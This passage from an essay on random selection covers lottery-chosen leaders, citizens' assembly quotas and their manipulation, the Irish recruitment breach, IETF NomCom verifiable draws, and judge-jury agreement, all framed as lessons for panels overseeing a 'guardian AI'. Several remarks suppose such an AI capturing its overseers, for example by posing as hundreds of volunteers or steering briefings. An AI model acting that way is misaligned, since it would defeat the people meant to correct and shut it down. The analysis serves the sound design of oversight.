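| Lottery among the best three | about 3.5 | 25 of 48 | 13 of 48 |
| Lottery among all six | about 1.5 | 17 of 48 | 14 of 48 |

The last column follows from correlations that Berger and colleagues report. The lead of 1.5 under a pure lottery is due to chance, since on average it should be zero.

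They mainly conclude that overconfident leaders abused their power less when chosen by a lottery among the best than when they had won a competition. They argue that winning confirms such people's belief that they are exceptional, while being drawn reminds them that they were lucky. This result is less impressive because, as the last column shows, the selection method barely affected how many leaders exploited their groups. It mainly affected which ones did. Overconfidence was associated with selfishness after a competition but not after a draw among the best.

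The experiment also provides little evidence about the harm of choosing a less able leader. Dividing a sum of money once takes no skill, so a leader who knew fewer capital cities did not leave the group worse off. Berger and colleagues offer a formal model in which a well-designed mixture of competition and lottery always outperforms competition alone, but it assumes that the random element removes the trigger for bad behaviour, which is the point in dispute.

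### When a shortlist is worth drawing from

A draw among the best three gave up about half of the best scorer's lead because each group had only six members, so half of them made the shortlist. The loss is smaller with more applicants. If ability follows a bell curve and the selectors rank people correctly, a draw among the best three of six keeps about 56% of the top person's advantage over the average. Among the best three of 20 it keeps about 79%, and among the best three of 100 about 88%. A lottery therefore loses little when there are many qualified candidates, unless one is far better than the rest, as Euler was. Even if the selectors recognise that person's ability, a draw among three will pass them over two times out of three.

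A shortlist could ensure that the overseers of a guardian AI have a minimum of technical knowledge, which a draw from the whole population would not. But whoever writes the list gains the influence that the Medici had in Florence. Basel's rules reduced this danger by having three randomly formed groups name one candidate each, so a faction that controlled one group could choose only one candidate. In Mexico, a single committee wrote the whole list.

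A recent Swiss proposal was closer to the Mexican model. *Tirage au sort et politique* (Mellina, Dupuis and Chollet, 2020) describes a popular initiative, financed by the millionaire Adrian Gasser, to choose federal judges by lot on the grounds that they depended too much on political parties. A commission of experts would have screened the candidates, and judges would have served until the age of 68 without having to seek re-election. The plan would have taken the final choice of judges away from the parties, but the Federal Council, the national government, would have appointed the experts. Swiss voters rejected the plan in November 2021.

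## Citizens' assemblies: who ends up in the room

Under the Swiss proposal, experts would have decided which judges could enter the draw. A citizens' assembly has no such screening. Its organisers invite people at random from the whole population and draw the panel from those who accept, so the pool is largely self-selected. The format is now common. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 assemblies, citizens' juries and similar processes in 28 countries between 1979 and 2023.

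### The two-stage lottery

In 2003 the Canadian province of British Columbia set up the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform to decide whether the province needed a new electoral system. The assembly's *How members were selected* describes the draw.

1. The province's election agency picked 200 names by computer from the voters' list in each of 79 districts. Half were men and half women, and their ages matched those of the district. All 15,800 people got a letter of invitation.
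2. Those who expressed interest formed the pool for their district. If the replies lacked a particular age group of men or women, the organisers sent more letters.
3. A first draw picked up to 20 people from each pool and invited them to a meeting, where they heard about the workload and the pay. Each then declared in public whether they were eligible and still interested.
4. The names of those who said yes to both went into sealed envelopes and then into a hat. A second draw picked one man and one woman from each district.

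When six of the 158 people drawn dropped out or died, the organisers drew substitutes from the remaining envelopes. The provincial cabinet also approved two more members from the pool, both Aboriginal. This was a sensible correction, but it gave the government a small say in who joined.

In all, 23,034 people received a letter and 1,715 agreed to stand, or about 7%, which is a fairly high rate. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that, according to practitioners, typically only 2% to 5% of the people they contact are willing to take part. Ireland sent 34,000 invitations for two assemblies in 2022 and got just over 3,700 responses, or about 11%, according to *Taoiseach announces appointment of Aoibhinn Ni Shuilleabhain and Jim Gavin as chairs* (Dublin People, 2022).

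So organisers can truthfully say that they drew both the invitations and the panel at random, even though nine in ten people or more removed themselves in between. With acceptance rates this low, even a tiny organised minority can fill much of the pool. Suppose a lobby has the loyalty of 1% of the population and all of its supporters accept when invited, while only 3% of other people do. Its share of the pool is then

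$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.03} \approx 25\%.$$

Who reaches the pool also depends on whether invitations go to households or individuals. Ireland sent its 2022 letters to households, and each household could put forward one adult. Someone living alone therefore had a better chance of reaching the pool than someone living with three other adults, whose family decided which of them applied.

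Organisers use quotas to correct imbalances among volunteers. If a fifth of the population is over 65, roughly a fifth of the panel must be too, even if few people that age volunteered. But quotas can only correct for traits that organisers ask about. Ireland's 2022 selection balanced gender, age and location, so the panel could still have been unbalanced in how much members trusted the government or whether they had ties to an industry.

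Flanigan and colleagues tried to undo self-selection more thoroughly. If person *i* accepts an invitation with probability $q_i$, their method gives that person a selection probability of

$$\pi_i = k\,\frac{1/q_i}{\sum_{j} 1/q_j},$$

where *k* is the panel size and the sum runs over everyone in the pool. A volunteer from a group that accepts half as often gets twice the chance, so everyone in the population starts out with a nearly equal chance of serving. Organisers rarely know anything about the people who ignored the letter, so Flanigan and colleagues estimate the acceptance rates by comparing volunteers with a survey of the general public. The estimate is only as good as the questions both groups answered. It would miss the lobby in the example above unless the survey asked about membership.

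### How quotas reward a lie

Quotas make selection probabilities unequal, sometimes drastically. Suppose a panel of 20 must have ten members with a university degree and ten without, but the pool consists of 180 graduates and 20 people without degrees. Each graduate has a 5.6% chance of being picked (10 in 180), while each person without a degree has a 50% chance (10 in 20).

A graduate who claims to have no degree becomes one of 21 people competing for ten places, which raises his chance of selection to 48%. If 20 graduates do the same, they take on average five of the ten places meant for people without degrees, while the panel still appears perfectly balanced in its records.

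Two quotas together can almost exclude the largest group of volunteers. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) describes a type of pool in which this happens, illustrated here with invented numbers. Of 1,000 volunteers, 250 are men with degrees, 250 are women without, 499 are women with degrees, and one is a man without a degree. The panel of 20 must have exactly 10 women and exactly 10 graduates. Each female graduate counts towards both quotas, so the panel needs a man without a degree to balance her. There is only one such man, so the panel can include at most one of the 499 female graduates, and only if he serves too.

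A computer program has to decide how often he serves, and the usual aim is to make everyone's chances as equal as the quotas allow. That can mean several things:

- Leximin, which a group including Flanigan published in *Nature* in 2021, raises the lowest selection probability as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.
- Minimax lowers the highest selection probability as far as possible.
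- Goldilocks, which Baharav and Flanigan propose, penalises both extremes. It minimises

$$\frac{\text{highest chance}}{k/n} + \frac{k/n}{\text{lowest chance}},$$

where *n* is the size of the pool and *k*/*n* is the average chance, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

If the man without a degree serves with probability *q*, each female graduate has a chance of *q*/499. The Goldilocks formula becomes *q*/0.02 + 0.02 × 499/*q*, which is smallest when *q* is about 45%. The table gives the results for all three methods and for a fourth, maximum entropy, which makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. The last two columns are for one of the 250 male graduates.

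| Method | The man without a degree | Each female graduate | Male graduate, telling the truth | Same man, claiming no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Maximum entropy | 46% | 0.09% | 3.8% | 38% |
| Goldilocks | 45% | 0.09% | 3.8% | 32% |
| Minimax | 4% | 0.008% | 4% | 4% |

Under Leximin, a person can raise their chance of selection from 3.6% to 100% with one lie. Minimax removes the reward for lying, but gives each female graduate only about a 1 in 12,500 chance of selection. The other two methods fall in between.

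### What the algorithms can guarantee

The example is extreme because it contains a single man without a degree. Baharav and Flanigan prove a general limit for pools in which every combination of traits is reasonably common. If *c* people in a pool of *n* coordinate their lies, the gain to any of them under Goldilocks is at most proportional to √*c*/*n*. Under Leximin, it can be proportional to *c*/*n*. If 1% of the pool lies and the pool grows from 1,000 to 100,000 people, the Goldilocks limit falls to a tenth of its previous value, while the Leximin gain need not shrink. Baharav and Flanigan also prove that no algorithm can limit the gains from lying substantially better while guaranteeing volunteers as high a minimum chance of selection.

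They then tested the methods on nine pools from real assemblies. In seven of them, Goldilocks came within 10% of both the highest possible minimum chance of selection and the lowest possible maximum. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because in four of the nine pools the quotas gave somebody a 100% chance under any method, so every method matched the lowest possible maximum there. Leximin's maximum was up to 3.5 times the lowest possible, and Minimax gave some volunteers practically no chance in eight of the nine pools.

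Baharav and Flanigan also simulated a single liar who claims, for each trait, to belong to whichever group is most underrepresented in the pool. Doubling the pool reduced what this person could gain under Goldilocks but not under an algorithm closely related to Leximin. Sending more letters is therefore a practical defence with Goldilocks, but not with every algorithm.

How often volunteers lie about themselves is unclear. Practitioners told Baharav and Flanigan that some misreport, usually by claiming to belong to a marginalised group, and especially where the claim is hard to check. These volunteers seem to act alone, which is reassuring about present-day assemblies, but few people have had much reason to organise coordinated lying. A quota on age is fairly safe because organisers can ask for a birth certificate. A quota on political opinion helps to keep a panel balanced, but an interested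 party could tell its supporters which opinion to claim.

A complicated algorithm could also let organisers quietly stack the panel. Some organisers now have the software produce 1,000 panels that all meet the quotas, publish them with the names removed, and pick one in public by drawing three digits from a lottery machine. Anyone can work out a volunteer's selection probability by counting how many of the 1,000 panels include that person. Baharav and Flanigan find that reducing the Goldilocks lottery to such a list barely changes anyone's chances. People still can't tell from the list whether the volunteers are who they say they are.

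### Maximum entropy

*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, April 2026) presents a practical way to carry out the maximum-entropy method from the table. Entropy measures unpredictability, and it is highest when all valid panels are equally likely. One way to achieve this is to draw 20 people from the pool, check whether they meet the quotas, and start again if they don't. This would take far too long, so the software counts the valid panels efficiently and uses the counts to guide the draw. It found a panel within 20 minutes for 78 of 86 real lotteries.

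Leximin and Goldilocks, as organisers normally run them, choose among only a small number of panels. Some volunteers therefore almost always serve together, which would be worrying if they were allies, and certain kinds of people may never appear. De Azevedo and Gölz removed one quota at a time, such as the one on age, and checked how often the panels still met it by luck. With the older software, many of these quotas had no chance of being met. The maximum-entropy panels met them more often and contained more varied combinations of traits.

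Unpredictability also makes bribery harder, which is why Athens drew its jurors on the morning of the trial. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, under the assumptions of earlier work, no method resists misreporting better than theirs. Goldilocks has a similar guarantee under stronger assumptions, so the two methods are hard to rank.

Maximum entropy is less fair to individuals than Leximin or Goldilocks. In the 47 lotteries where all the methods could be compared, the volunteer least likely to be selected typically had a 0.8% chance under maximum entropy and about 5% under Leximin or Goldilocks. A second version of the software aims for Leximin's or Goldilocks's selection probabilities and makes the draw as unpredictable as those probabilities allow, but it is slower and handled only about half of the lotteries.

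### People who drop out

The panel that meets is rarely the one that was drawn, because months may pass before the meeting and some people don't turn up. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined 25 assemblies in Canada and the United States. Dropout was highest among groups that quotas are often meant to protect: young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without stable housing and those with the least education.

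Organisers usually keep alternates on standby and must choose them before knowing which members will leave. Assos and colleagues estimate from past assemblies how likely each member is to drop out, then pick the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In tests on real data, this method produced more representative panels with fewer alternates than the usual rules of thumb.

However, this method doesn't draw the alternates by lot. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) point out in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* that it often picks particular people with certainty. An interested party who could predict those picks would know whom to approach or which traits to claim. Their own method selects a panel that can absorb dropouts and lets organisers set a minimum and maximum for everyone's selection probability. It also prepares for dropout rates that differ from the estimates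 and for people leaving in groups, for example because of bad weather. Narrowing the permitted range of probabilities makes the final panel less representative, at a roughly steady rate. Preparing for too much bad luck turned out to be worse than preparing for too little.

### The Irish recruiter

Replacements caused the best-documented selection failure in a modern assembly. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 had 99 members and considered five topics, including abortion. It hired a polling company, RED C, whose interviewers went door to door in randomly chosen areas and filled quotas for gender, age and social class. RED C also recruited 99 substitutes at the start.

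This was not enough. The Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* records that 53 members had to be replaced over the assembly's life, including 20 who had agreed to serve but never came to a meeting. After its November 2017 meeting, the assembly needed 13 new members by January. RTÉ's *Citizens' Assembly agreed with recruiters' pay rise* reported that the search fell over Christmas and that the assembly agreed to pay the recruiters more because the job was late and complicated.

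One recruiter supplied seven of the 13 replacement members without knocking on any doors. According to a company audit quoted in Newstalk's *It has emerged that seven replacement members were recently chosen outside of*, the recruiter asked family and friends whether they knew anyone who fitted the criteria, then interviewed those people by phone. Three other recruiters found the remaining six properly.

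RED C's safeguard against this was its 2016 validation questionnaire, the script for its follow-up calls. It asked new members how the company had first approached them, and "by telephone" was one of the answers that should have ended the process. The seven still joined the assembly and voted at the meeting of 13–14 January 2018, which dealt with how Ireland runs its referendums. The assembly's secretariat then discovered the breach through a randomised check of recruitment.

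The Citizens' Assembly's *Statement from the Citizens Assembly* sets out the consequences. The seven could take no further part. The chair, the retired judge Mary Laffoy, decided that nobody could determine the majority view on four of the questions. One had passed with 52% and another with 51%. If 100 people had voted and all seven had been on the winning side, removing them would have cut 51% to 47%. The assembly published the audit and promised to describe the affair in its report to parliament. RED C suspended the recruiter and apologised.

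The seven had attended only that one weekend, long after the assembly voted on abortion in April 2017. Opponents of the assembly's abortion recommendations still questioned them. The Journal reported that a spokeswoman for the Pro Life Campaign called for an investigation of the whole process, and that Eamon Scanlon, a member of parliament, wanted the government to postpone the abortion referendum. The referendum went ahead in May, and about two-thirds of voters approved removing the constitutional ban.

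There is no sign that anyone asked the recruiter to do this, and the most likely motive seems to be saving time. But an interested party could have filled seven seats the same way by winning over one modestly paid employee, and no algorithm for drawing a panel would have detected it. British Columbia avoided this danger by drawing replacements from envelopes it had already sealed.

Ireland later dropped door-to-door recruitment. From 2022 the secretariat handled recruitment itself, posting invitations to random households. Participedia, an online collection of case studies, attributes the change to dissatisfaction with three market research firms that had worked for earlier assemblies. The official explanation, in the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* for the Dublin assembly, mentions better geographic spread and a better random selection process, but not the events of 2018. The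 Irish Times' *An unintended bias in the Citizens’ Assembly* noted that members of the earlier assembly came from only 16 of the country's 26 counties.

### Who briefs the panel

Even a panel drawn perfectly by lot depends on people who were not chosen that way. In Ireland, the government appointed Laffoy as chair, and the resolution that created the assembly fixed its topics. To keep campaigners out, recruiters asked people whether they had ever acted for a group lobbying on any of those topics and excluded those who said yes, though the groups could still make submissions. The rule stopped open advocates from becoming members, but it relied on honest answers and left the organisers to decide which outsiders the members would hear.

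Those decisions are hard to judge from outside. The Dominion (2004) reported that in September 2004 nine people who had spoken at public hearings presented their views to the British Columbia assembly, and that eight of them wanted to change the electoral system. Somebody may have picked speakers to favour reform, or few people who were happy with the existing system may have bothered to attend a hearing. The assembly went on to recommend a new system almost unanimously, but we can't tell from the list of speakers alone how much they contributed to that decision.

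France's Citizens' Convention for Climate offers better evidence because researchers observed it closely. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 people recruited by random phone calls worked on ways to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions. The government had already set the target of cutting them by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". A governance committee planned the sessions, professional facilitators ran them, experts advised the members, and lawyers helped turn their ideas into draft legislation.

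Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the proceedings, asked in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (2022) whether all this help had taken the decisions out of the members' hands. They concluded that the organisers' input was significant but that the members kept their freedom of choice and their creativity. That is encouraging, but observers can miss hidden pressure. Nobody ran a second convention with different experts, which would be the most direct test of how much the choice of experts mattered. The French organisers also had no obvious wish to deceive the members. A facilitator with a stake in the outcome could steer the members while leaving them feeling just as free. An AI that handled the briefings, the agenda and the drafting would combine roles that France had divided among several groups.

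### What governments did with the results

The French convention made 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. The government weakened others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. When the members met again in early 2021 to grade how the government had treated their proposals, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

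British Columbia's government made a firmer commitment. The assembly was free to design any electoral system it liked, but the government decided how much support the proposal would need. It promised a referendum and agreed to introduce the new system if 60% of voters approved, along with a majority in 60% of the districts, as Ratner explains in *The BC Citizens' Assembly*. In May 2005 the proposal easily met the district requirement but won the support of nearly 58% of voters, short of the required 60%, so the province kept its old system.

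In Ireland, by contrast, assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to constitutional change. Irish governments put each question to a referendum that needed only a simple majority, and enough politicians wanted an answer. How the countries drew their members had little to do with the difference.

### Should anyone defer to a panel?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving such panels the power to decide would require "blind deference" from everyone else. A panel may resemble the public when it first meets, but its members then spend months hearing evidence and change their minds. If they then disagree with the public, most people can't know whether they would have changed their minds too, and can't hold the members to account. Lafont would use panels to inform public debate or to challenge decisions, but not to replace a decision by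 the citizens themselves.

The French study gives this objection some support because it found that the convention produced agreement among its members but little enthusiasm among the wider public. Landa and Pevnick's warning about dependence on permanent staff gives outsiders another reason not to defer.

Defenders of assemblies can answer Lafont with the Irish referendums, in which voters heard the arguments themselves before deciding. Bagg's narrow review juries also avoid much of the objection, since they don't have to stand in for public opinion. These juries are a better model than the French convention for the overseers of a guardian AI, but part of Lafont's problem remains. If overseers entered office suspicious and became trusting after a long series of briefings, outsiders couldn't tell from the change alone whether the evidence had convinced them or the briefings had misled them.

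## The Internet Engineering Task Force: a draw that anyone can recompute

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. It has no formal membership, and so no electoral roll. To choose its leaders, it draws ten volunteers by lot each year to form a nominating committee, the NomCom. The committee fills about half the seats on the IETF's two main leadership bodies, the Internet Engineering Steering Group and the Internet Architecture Board, and a few other posts. As in a citizens' assembly, the pool is self-selected. But the IETF publishes every volunteer's name and employer, and anyone with a computer can repeat the draw.

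### Who can be drawn

*IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, 2020), known to engineers as RFC 8713, sets out the committee's rules. Neither members of the leadership bodies nor the organisation's staff can volunteer. The president of the Internet Society, a related non-profit, appoints a chair who runs the draw but has no vote on candidates. The committee proposes one person for each open post, never one of its own members, and another body must confirm the choice. For example, the sitting Architecture Board reviews candidates for the Steering Group, so current leaders keep some say over who their colleagues are.

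Volunteers once had to have attended three of the last five meetings in person. After the pandemic, *Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023) widened the rule. Logging in to one session online now counts as attending a meeting. People also qualify if they have recently chaired a working group or served as its secretary, or have written at least two IETF documents in the past five years.

No more than two members may have the same main employer, so that no company can dominate the committee.

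### The draw, step by step

The method comes from Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, also known as RFC 3797.

1. The chair publishes a numbered list of volunteers and allows time for people to dispute it.
2. The chair names several future events that will supply random numbers, such as particular lottery draws on particular dates. Nobody in the IETF may have any influence over them.
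3. After the events, the chair sorts the numbers from each source and joins them into one line of text.
4. A hash function called MD5 turns this text into a very large number. The same text always gives the same result, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Adding a counter to the text (0, 1, 2 and so on) produces as many of these numbers as the draw needs.
5. The chair divides the first number by the size of the pool. The remainder, plus one, is the position of the first person selected. That person leaves the list, and the second number picks from those who are left.
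6. If a name belongs to an employer that already has two members, the chair passes over it and continues.
7. The chair publishes the result. Anyone can challenge it for at least a week, and the chair has 48 hours to offer a resolution.

For a pool of *P* people, the position of the *i*-th person drawn, among those still on the list, is

$$\text{position}_i = \big(h_i \bmod (P-i+1)\big) + 1,$$

where $h_i$ is the *i*-th hash and "mod" means the remainder after division.

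In July 2026 the chair used lottery results from New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia. The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 9/10 Volunteers* (2026) gives all the numbers and hashes. Dividing the first hash by 168, the number of volunteers, leaves a remainder of 20, so the first member was number 21 on the list, Luis Contreras of Telefónica.

Suppose only ten people, A to J, had volunteered for three seats. The left half of the table shows whom the first three hashes of 2026 would have selected. The right half shows the result if the chair had deleted J from the list after the lotteries.

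| Hash | Ten names: divide by | Remainder | Selected | Without J: divide by | Remainder | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | A | 9 | 8 | I |
| Second | 9 | 6 | H | 8 | 1 | B |
| Third | 8 | 1 | C | 7 | 0 | A |

J had not won a seat, yet deleting J replaces H and C with I and B. A chair who wanted J on the committee could instead find a reason to disqualify D, which would select J, B and A. If the chair could also reorder the list, the lottery would not prevent manipulation, because the chair could seat any three friends by placing them at positions 1, 3 and 8.

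Eastlake therefore advises never changing the numbering after publication. If someone turns out to be ineligible, their name stays on the list and the chair skips it if it comes up. *ietf nomcom fiasco* (2006), a blog post, proposes removing the list from the calculation. A formula would combine the random numbers with each volunteer's email address to give a score, and the ten highest scores would win. Adding or removing one person would not change anyone else's score. The pool would still have to close before the lotteries, because a latecomer could otherwise try out email addresses until one scored well.

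The order of events matters as much as the arithmetic, and chairs have corrected it more than once. In 2021 the chair moved one source to a later date because its numbers would have come out before the deadline for disputing the list (IETF's *Corrrection*, 2021). The chair made a similar change in 2025 after complaints (IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process*, 2025). In 2026 the chair named the final set of lotteries on 8 July, the day of the first one and three days before the last (IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process*, 2026), although the rules recommend a week's notice. The last lottery, in New Zealand, could still produce 18.6 million sets of numbers, so nobody could have worked out the committee when the list became final.

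### Results that had to change

In 2006 the chair, Andrew Lange, ran the whole draw again. His announcement, *Selection Process Reset* (2006), gives two reasons. He had published the list late because of disputes over who was eligible, and it included a sitting member of the Architecture Board. That person had not been selected, but the extra name had affected the result. Lange removed it and repeated the calculation with new stock-market figures. He admitted that this was unfair to the people already told they would serve.

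Eastlake's advice from two years earlier would have made the second reason unnecessary, since the ineligible name could have stayed on the list. Redrawing is also risky. An interested party with a 30% chance of getting a committee it likes would have a 51% chance if it could force one new draw whenever it disliked the first. It could do this by keeping quiet about a mistake in the list and reporting it only if the result was bad. Thomson, a later chair, told volunteers that challenges would lead to a redraw with new random numbers, which makes this tactic possible. In 2025 the chair promised instead to mark ineligible people and skip them.

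Other corrections did not change the random numbers. In 2019 the chair recalculated the result because the limit of two members per employer had wrongly included the employers of the chair and the previous chair, according to IETF's *Updated Nomcom 2019-2020* (2019). The following year, IETF's *Nomcom 2020-2021* (2020) listed one of the ten members, Luigi Iannone, under Telecom Paris. After a challenge, IETF's *Second Updated Nomcom 2020-2021* (2020) listed him under Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. That made three Huawei members, so Tal Mizrahi lost his seat to an engineer from Juniper, a rival manufacturer, even though the hashes were right both times.

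### What an employer gains by sending volunteers

The pool had 143 people in 2020, 192 in 2025 and 168 in 2026. Four manufacturers account for 77 of the 192 names (40%) in IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025). The chances below, calculated from those numbers, are slightly too low because skipping surplus names from one company gives the others extra draws.

| Employer, 2025 | Volunteers | Chance of at least one seat | Chance of two seats |
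|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 30 | 83% | 48% |
| Cisco | 20 | 68% | 28% |
| Nokia | 15 | 57% | 18% |
| Juniper | 12 | 48% | 12% |
| An employer with one volunteer | 1 | 5% | – |

The limit stops a company from winning a third seat, but sending more people still makes the first two more likely. If Huawei had sent 60 volunteers instead of 30, its chance of two seats would have risen to about 80%. Five of the first 13 people drawn in 2026 were Huawei volunteers. The chair passed over three of them, and the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) shows the company with two of the ten seats. This doesn't prove that Huawei plans to influence the committee, since large manufacturers employ many of the engineers who do the IETF's work, and colleagues don't necessarily vote together.

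Duke calculates that, against 300 honest volunteers and with no limit on seats per employer, an attacker would need 365 volunteers for an even chance of taking six of the ten seats. With the limit, at least three employers would have to conspire, and Duke estimates that they would need 771 volunteers between them.

The second figure seems too high. Duke's formula treats all possible committees as equally likely, but the real procedure skips surplus names and keeps drawing, which helps employers with many volunteers. Allowing for this, about 570 people would give the three employers an even chance, and 771 would give them roughly two chances in three. Even 570 is about three times the whole 2025 pool, so somebody would probably notice. Six votes might also not be enough, because the chair decides what majority the committee needs. Getting seven seats would take at least four employers.

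Online attendance has made such an attack much easier. A volunteer used to need three trips of about five days each, but now needs only three logins over at least eight months, which are usually free. Duke warns that one person could register under several identities. A guardian AI able to pass as hundreds of different engineers online could fill a pool like this without recruiting anyone.

### Draws that outsiders could not check

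The Hot Lotto fraud shows the risk of having to trust the software behind a draw. Eddie Tipton was head of information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran lotteries for a group of American states. He added code to the number-generating software that made its results predictable on a few dates each year. In December 2010 he bought a winning Hot Lotto ticket worth about $16.5 million. The numbers looked random, and the fraud was discovered only because the people trying to claim the prize would not say who had bought the ticket. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 and was sentenced to up to 25 years in prison.

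These states relied on a programmer much as Venice relied on a boy to draw the balls. Under the IETF's method, anyone can run the same hash on their own computer, which would have exposed a fraud like Tipton's in the calculation itself. But the method still depends on honest lotteries for its inputs. Eastlake argues that anyone who rigged a lottery would do it to win money, which is what Tipton did. This is reassuring for a standards body, but less so for a panel that could shut down a guardian AI, because controlling that panel could be worth more than any jackpot. Using several lotteries helps only if the last one is secure, because someone who controlled the last draw and already knew the other results could test millions of combinations and pick one that produced a friendly panel.

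In 2018 Poland's Ministry of Justice introduced software that assigns cases to judges. The minister was also the country's chief prosecutor and so had an interest in who heard a case. The ministry refused to reveal the algorithm to the ePaństwo Foundation, a transparency group, but in 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the algorithm was public information. Even so, a defendant who knows the algorithm can't check a particular assignment without the random numbers and the list of available judges used to make it.

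Unexplained random numbers can cause suspicion for decades. Several widely used American encryption standards use elliptic curves, mathematical objects that the designers generated by hashing starting numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds in the late 1990s without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected that it had tried many seeds until one gave a curve with a secret weakness. According to a rumour, the seeds were themselves hashes of English sentences. In 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could recover the sentences (*Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*).

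Random numbers can also be too easy to reconstruct. Suppose the organisers of a panel used an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. If the clock counts seconds, a year has only about 31.5 million possible starting times, so an attacker's computer can try them all to find the one that gives the known output. If the organisers used the same run of numbers for a later draw, the attacker could predict the panel. An IETF chair avoids this by using public random numbers that do not exist until after the list is final.

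### After the draw

Recomputing a draw confirms that the published names follow from the published list and the lottery numbers, but not that the list is accurate. Volunteers state their own employers, and Duke notes that the IETF does not routinely check. A consultant may list himself as independent while one large client provides most of his income. Publishing the list at least lets colleagues object, as they did in 2020.

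Knowing the order of replacements in advance can also create pressure. Eastlake suggested that the chair draw more than ten names at the start, but an IETF reviewer objected that everyone would then know who was next in line, which might affect whether a member stepped down. For example, an employer could press one of its two members to resign if the next person on the list was an ally from another company. Eastlake (2024), in a draft of the same title, proposes a way to keep later rounds unpredictable. The 2026 draw still used the 2004 method.

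Members also serve much longer than an Athenian juror did. IETF's *2026-2027 Nominating Committee (NomCom)* (2026) schedules the draw for July and the committee's final choices for December, so anyone who wants to influence the members has almost five months to approach them. The Steering Group and the Architecture Board each send a representative, who cannot vote on candidates but can join every discussion. The limit of two members per employer applies only on the day of the draw. If a company hires a third member the following week, the rules do not allow anyone to be removed because of that change of employer.

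## Trial juries: how well randomly chosen people judge difficult evidence

Juries are the best-studied test of how much expertise is lost when people are chosen by lot, because courts draw jurors from the general public and then ask them to weigh forensic science or company accounts. The IETF, by contrast, draws its committee from engineers who already know the field. Athens elected its generals, and Basel let only qualified scholars into the draw for a professorship, so neither city tested how amateurs would have done the work. In a jury trial, a professional judge hears the same evidence as the jurors, so researchers can ask what the judge would have decided.

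### Judges and juries on the same cases

In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel compared juries' verdicts with those the judges would have reached, using questionnaires from 555 judges about 3,576 criminal trials in the 1950s. In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated the comparison with 318 serious criminal trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. They asked judges for their own verdict before the jury announced its decision, and also questioned jurors and lawyers.

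| | 1950s | 2000–01 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury both for conviction | 64% | 62% |
| Judge and jury both for acquittal | 14% | 13% |
| Only the judge for conviction | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury for conviction | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

The table counts half of the hung juries, which could not reach a verdict, as convictions and half as acquittals. If every hung jury counts as a disagreement, agreement falls to 75% in the 1950s study and 71% in the later one.

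Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because judges and juries both convict most defendants. In the later study, judges would have convicted in 81% of cases and juries convicted in 68%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree in about 61% of cases.

Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, since a judge and a jury can make the same mistake. Disagreement is more informative because, if each case has one correct verdict, either the judge or the jury must be wrong whenever they differ. With 25% disagreement, their average error rate must be at least 12.5%, and it is higher if they were sometimes wrong together. If their errors are independent, judges and juries could both be right about 85% of the time, or judges could be right 95% of the time and juries about 78%. The data fit both possibilities, and would also fit juries being more accurate than judges.

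Judges and juries seem to disagree mostly about how much proof is enough. In cases where judges rated the evidence as middling, they would have convicted 35 defendants whom the jury acquitted, while juries convicted ten whom the judge would have acquitted. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that both respond to evidence similarly, but juries need a stronger case before they convict. Kalven and Zeisel also suggested that close evidence "liberates" jurors to follow their own values, an idea that *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) re-examines. A lay panel might be equally reluctant to condemn a guardian AI on ambiguous evidence. That caution would protect the public if the AI had to prove that an action was safe, but it would protect the AI if the panel had to prove that it was dangerous.

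The rate at which judges and juries agreed varied widely by location, from 64% of cases in Washington and 66% in the Bronx to 88% in Los Angeles and 89% in Phoenix. Part of the gap may come from plea bargaining, which affects what kinds of cases reach a jury in each location.

### Complex trials

If jurors often failed to understand the evidence, they should disagree with judges more in complicated cases. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign of this, whether judges or jurors rated the complexity. This is decent evidence that confusion does not decide most verdicts. However, the trials were ordinary felony cases, probably few of them as hard as a large accounting fraud, and judges may struggle with the hardest evidence too.

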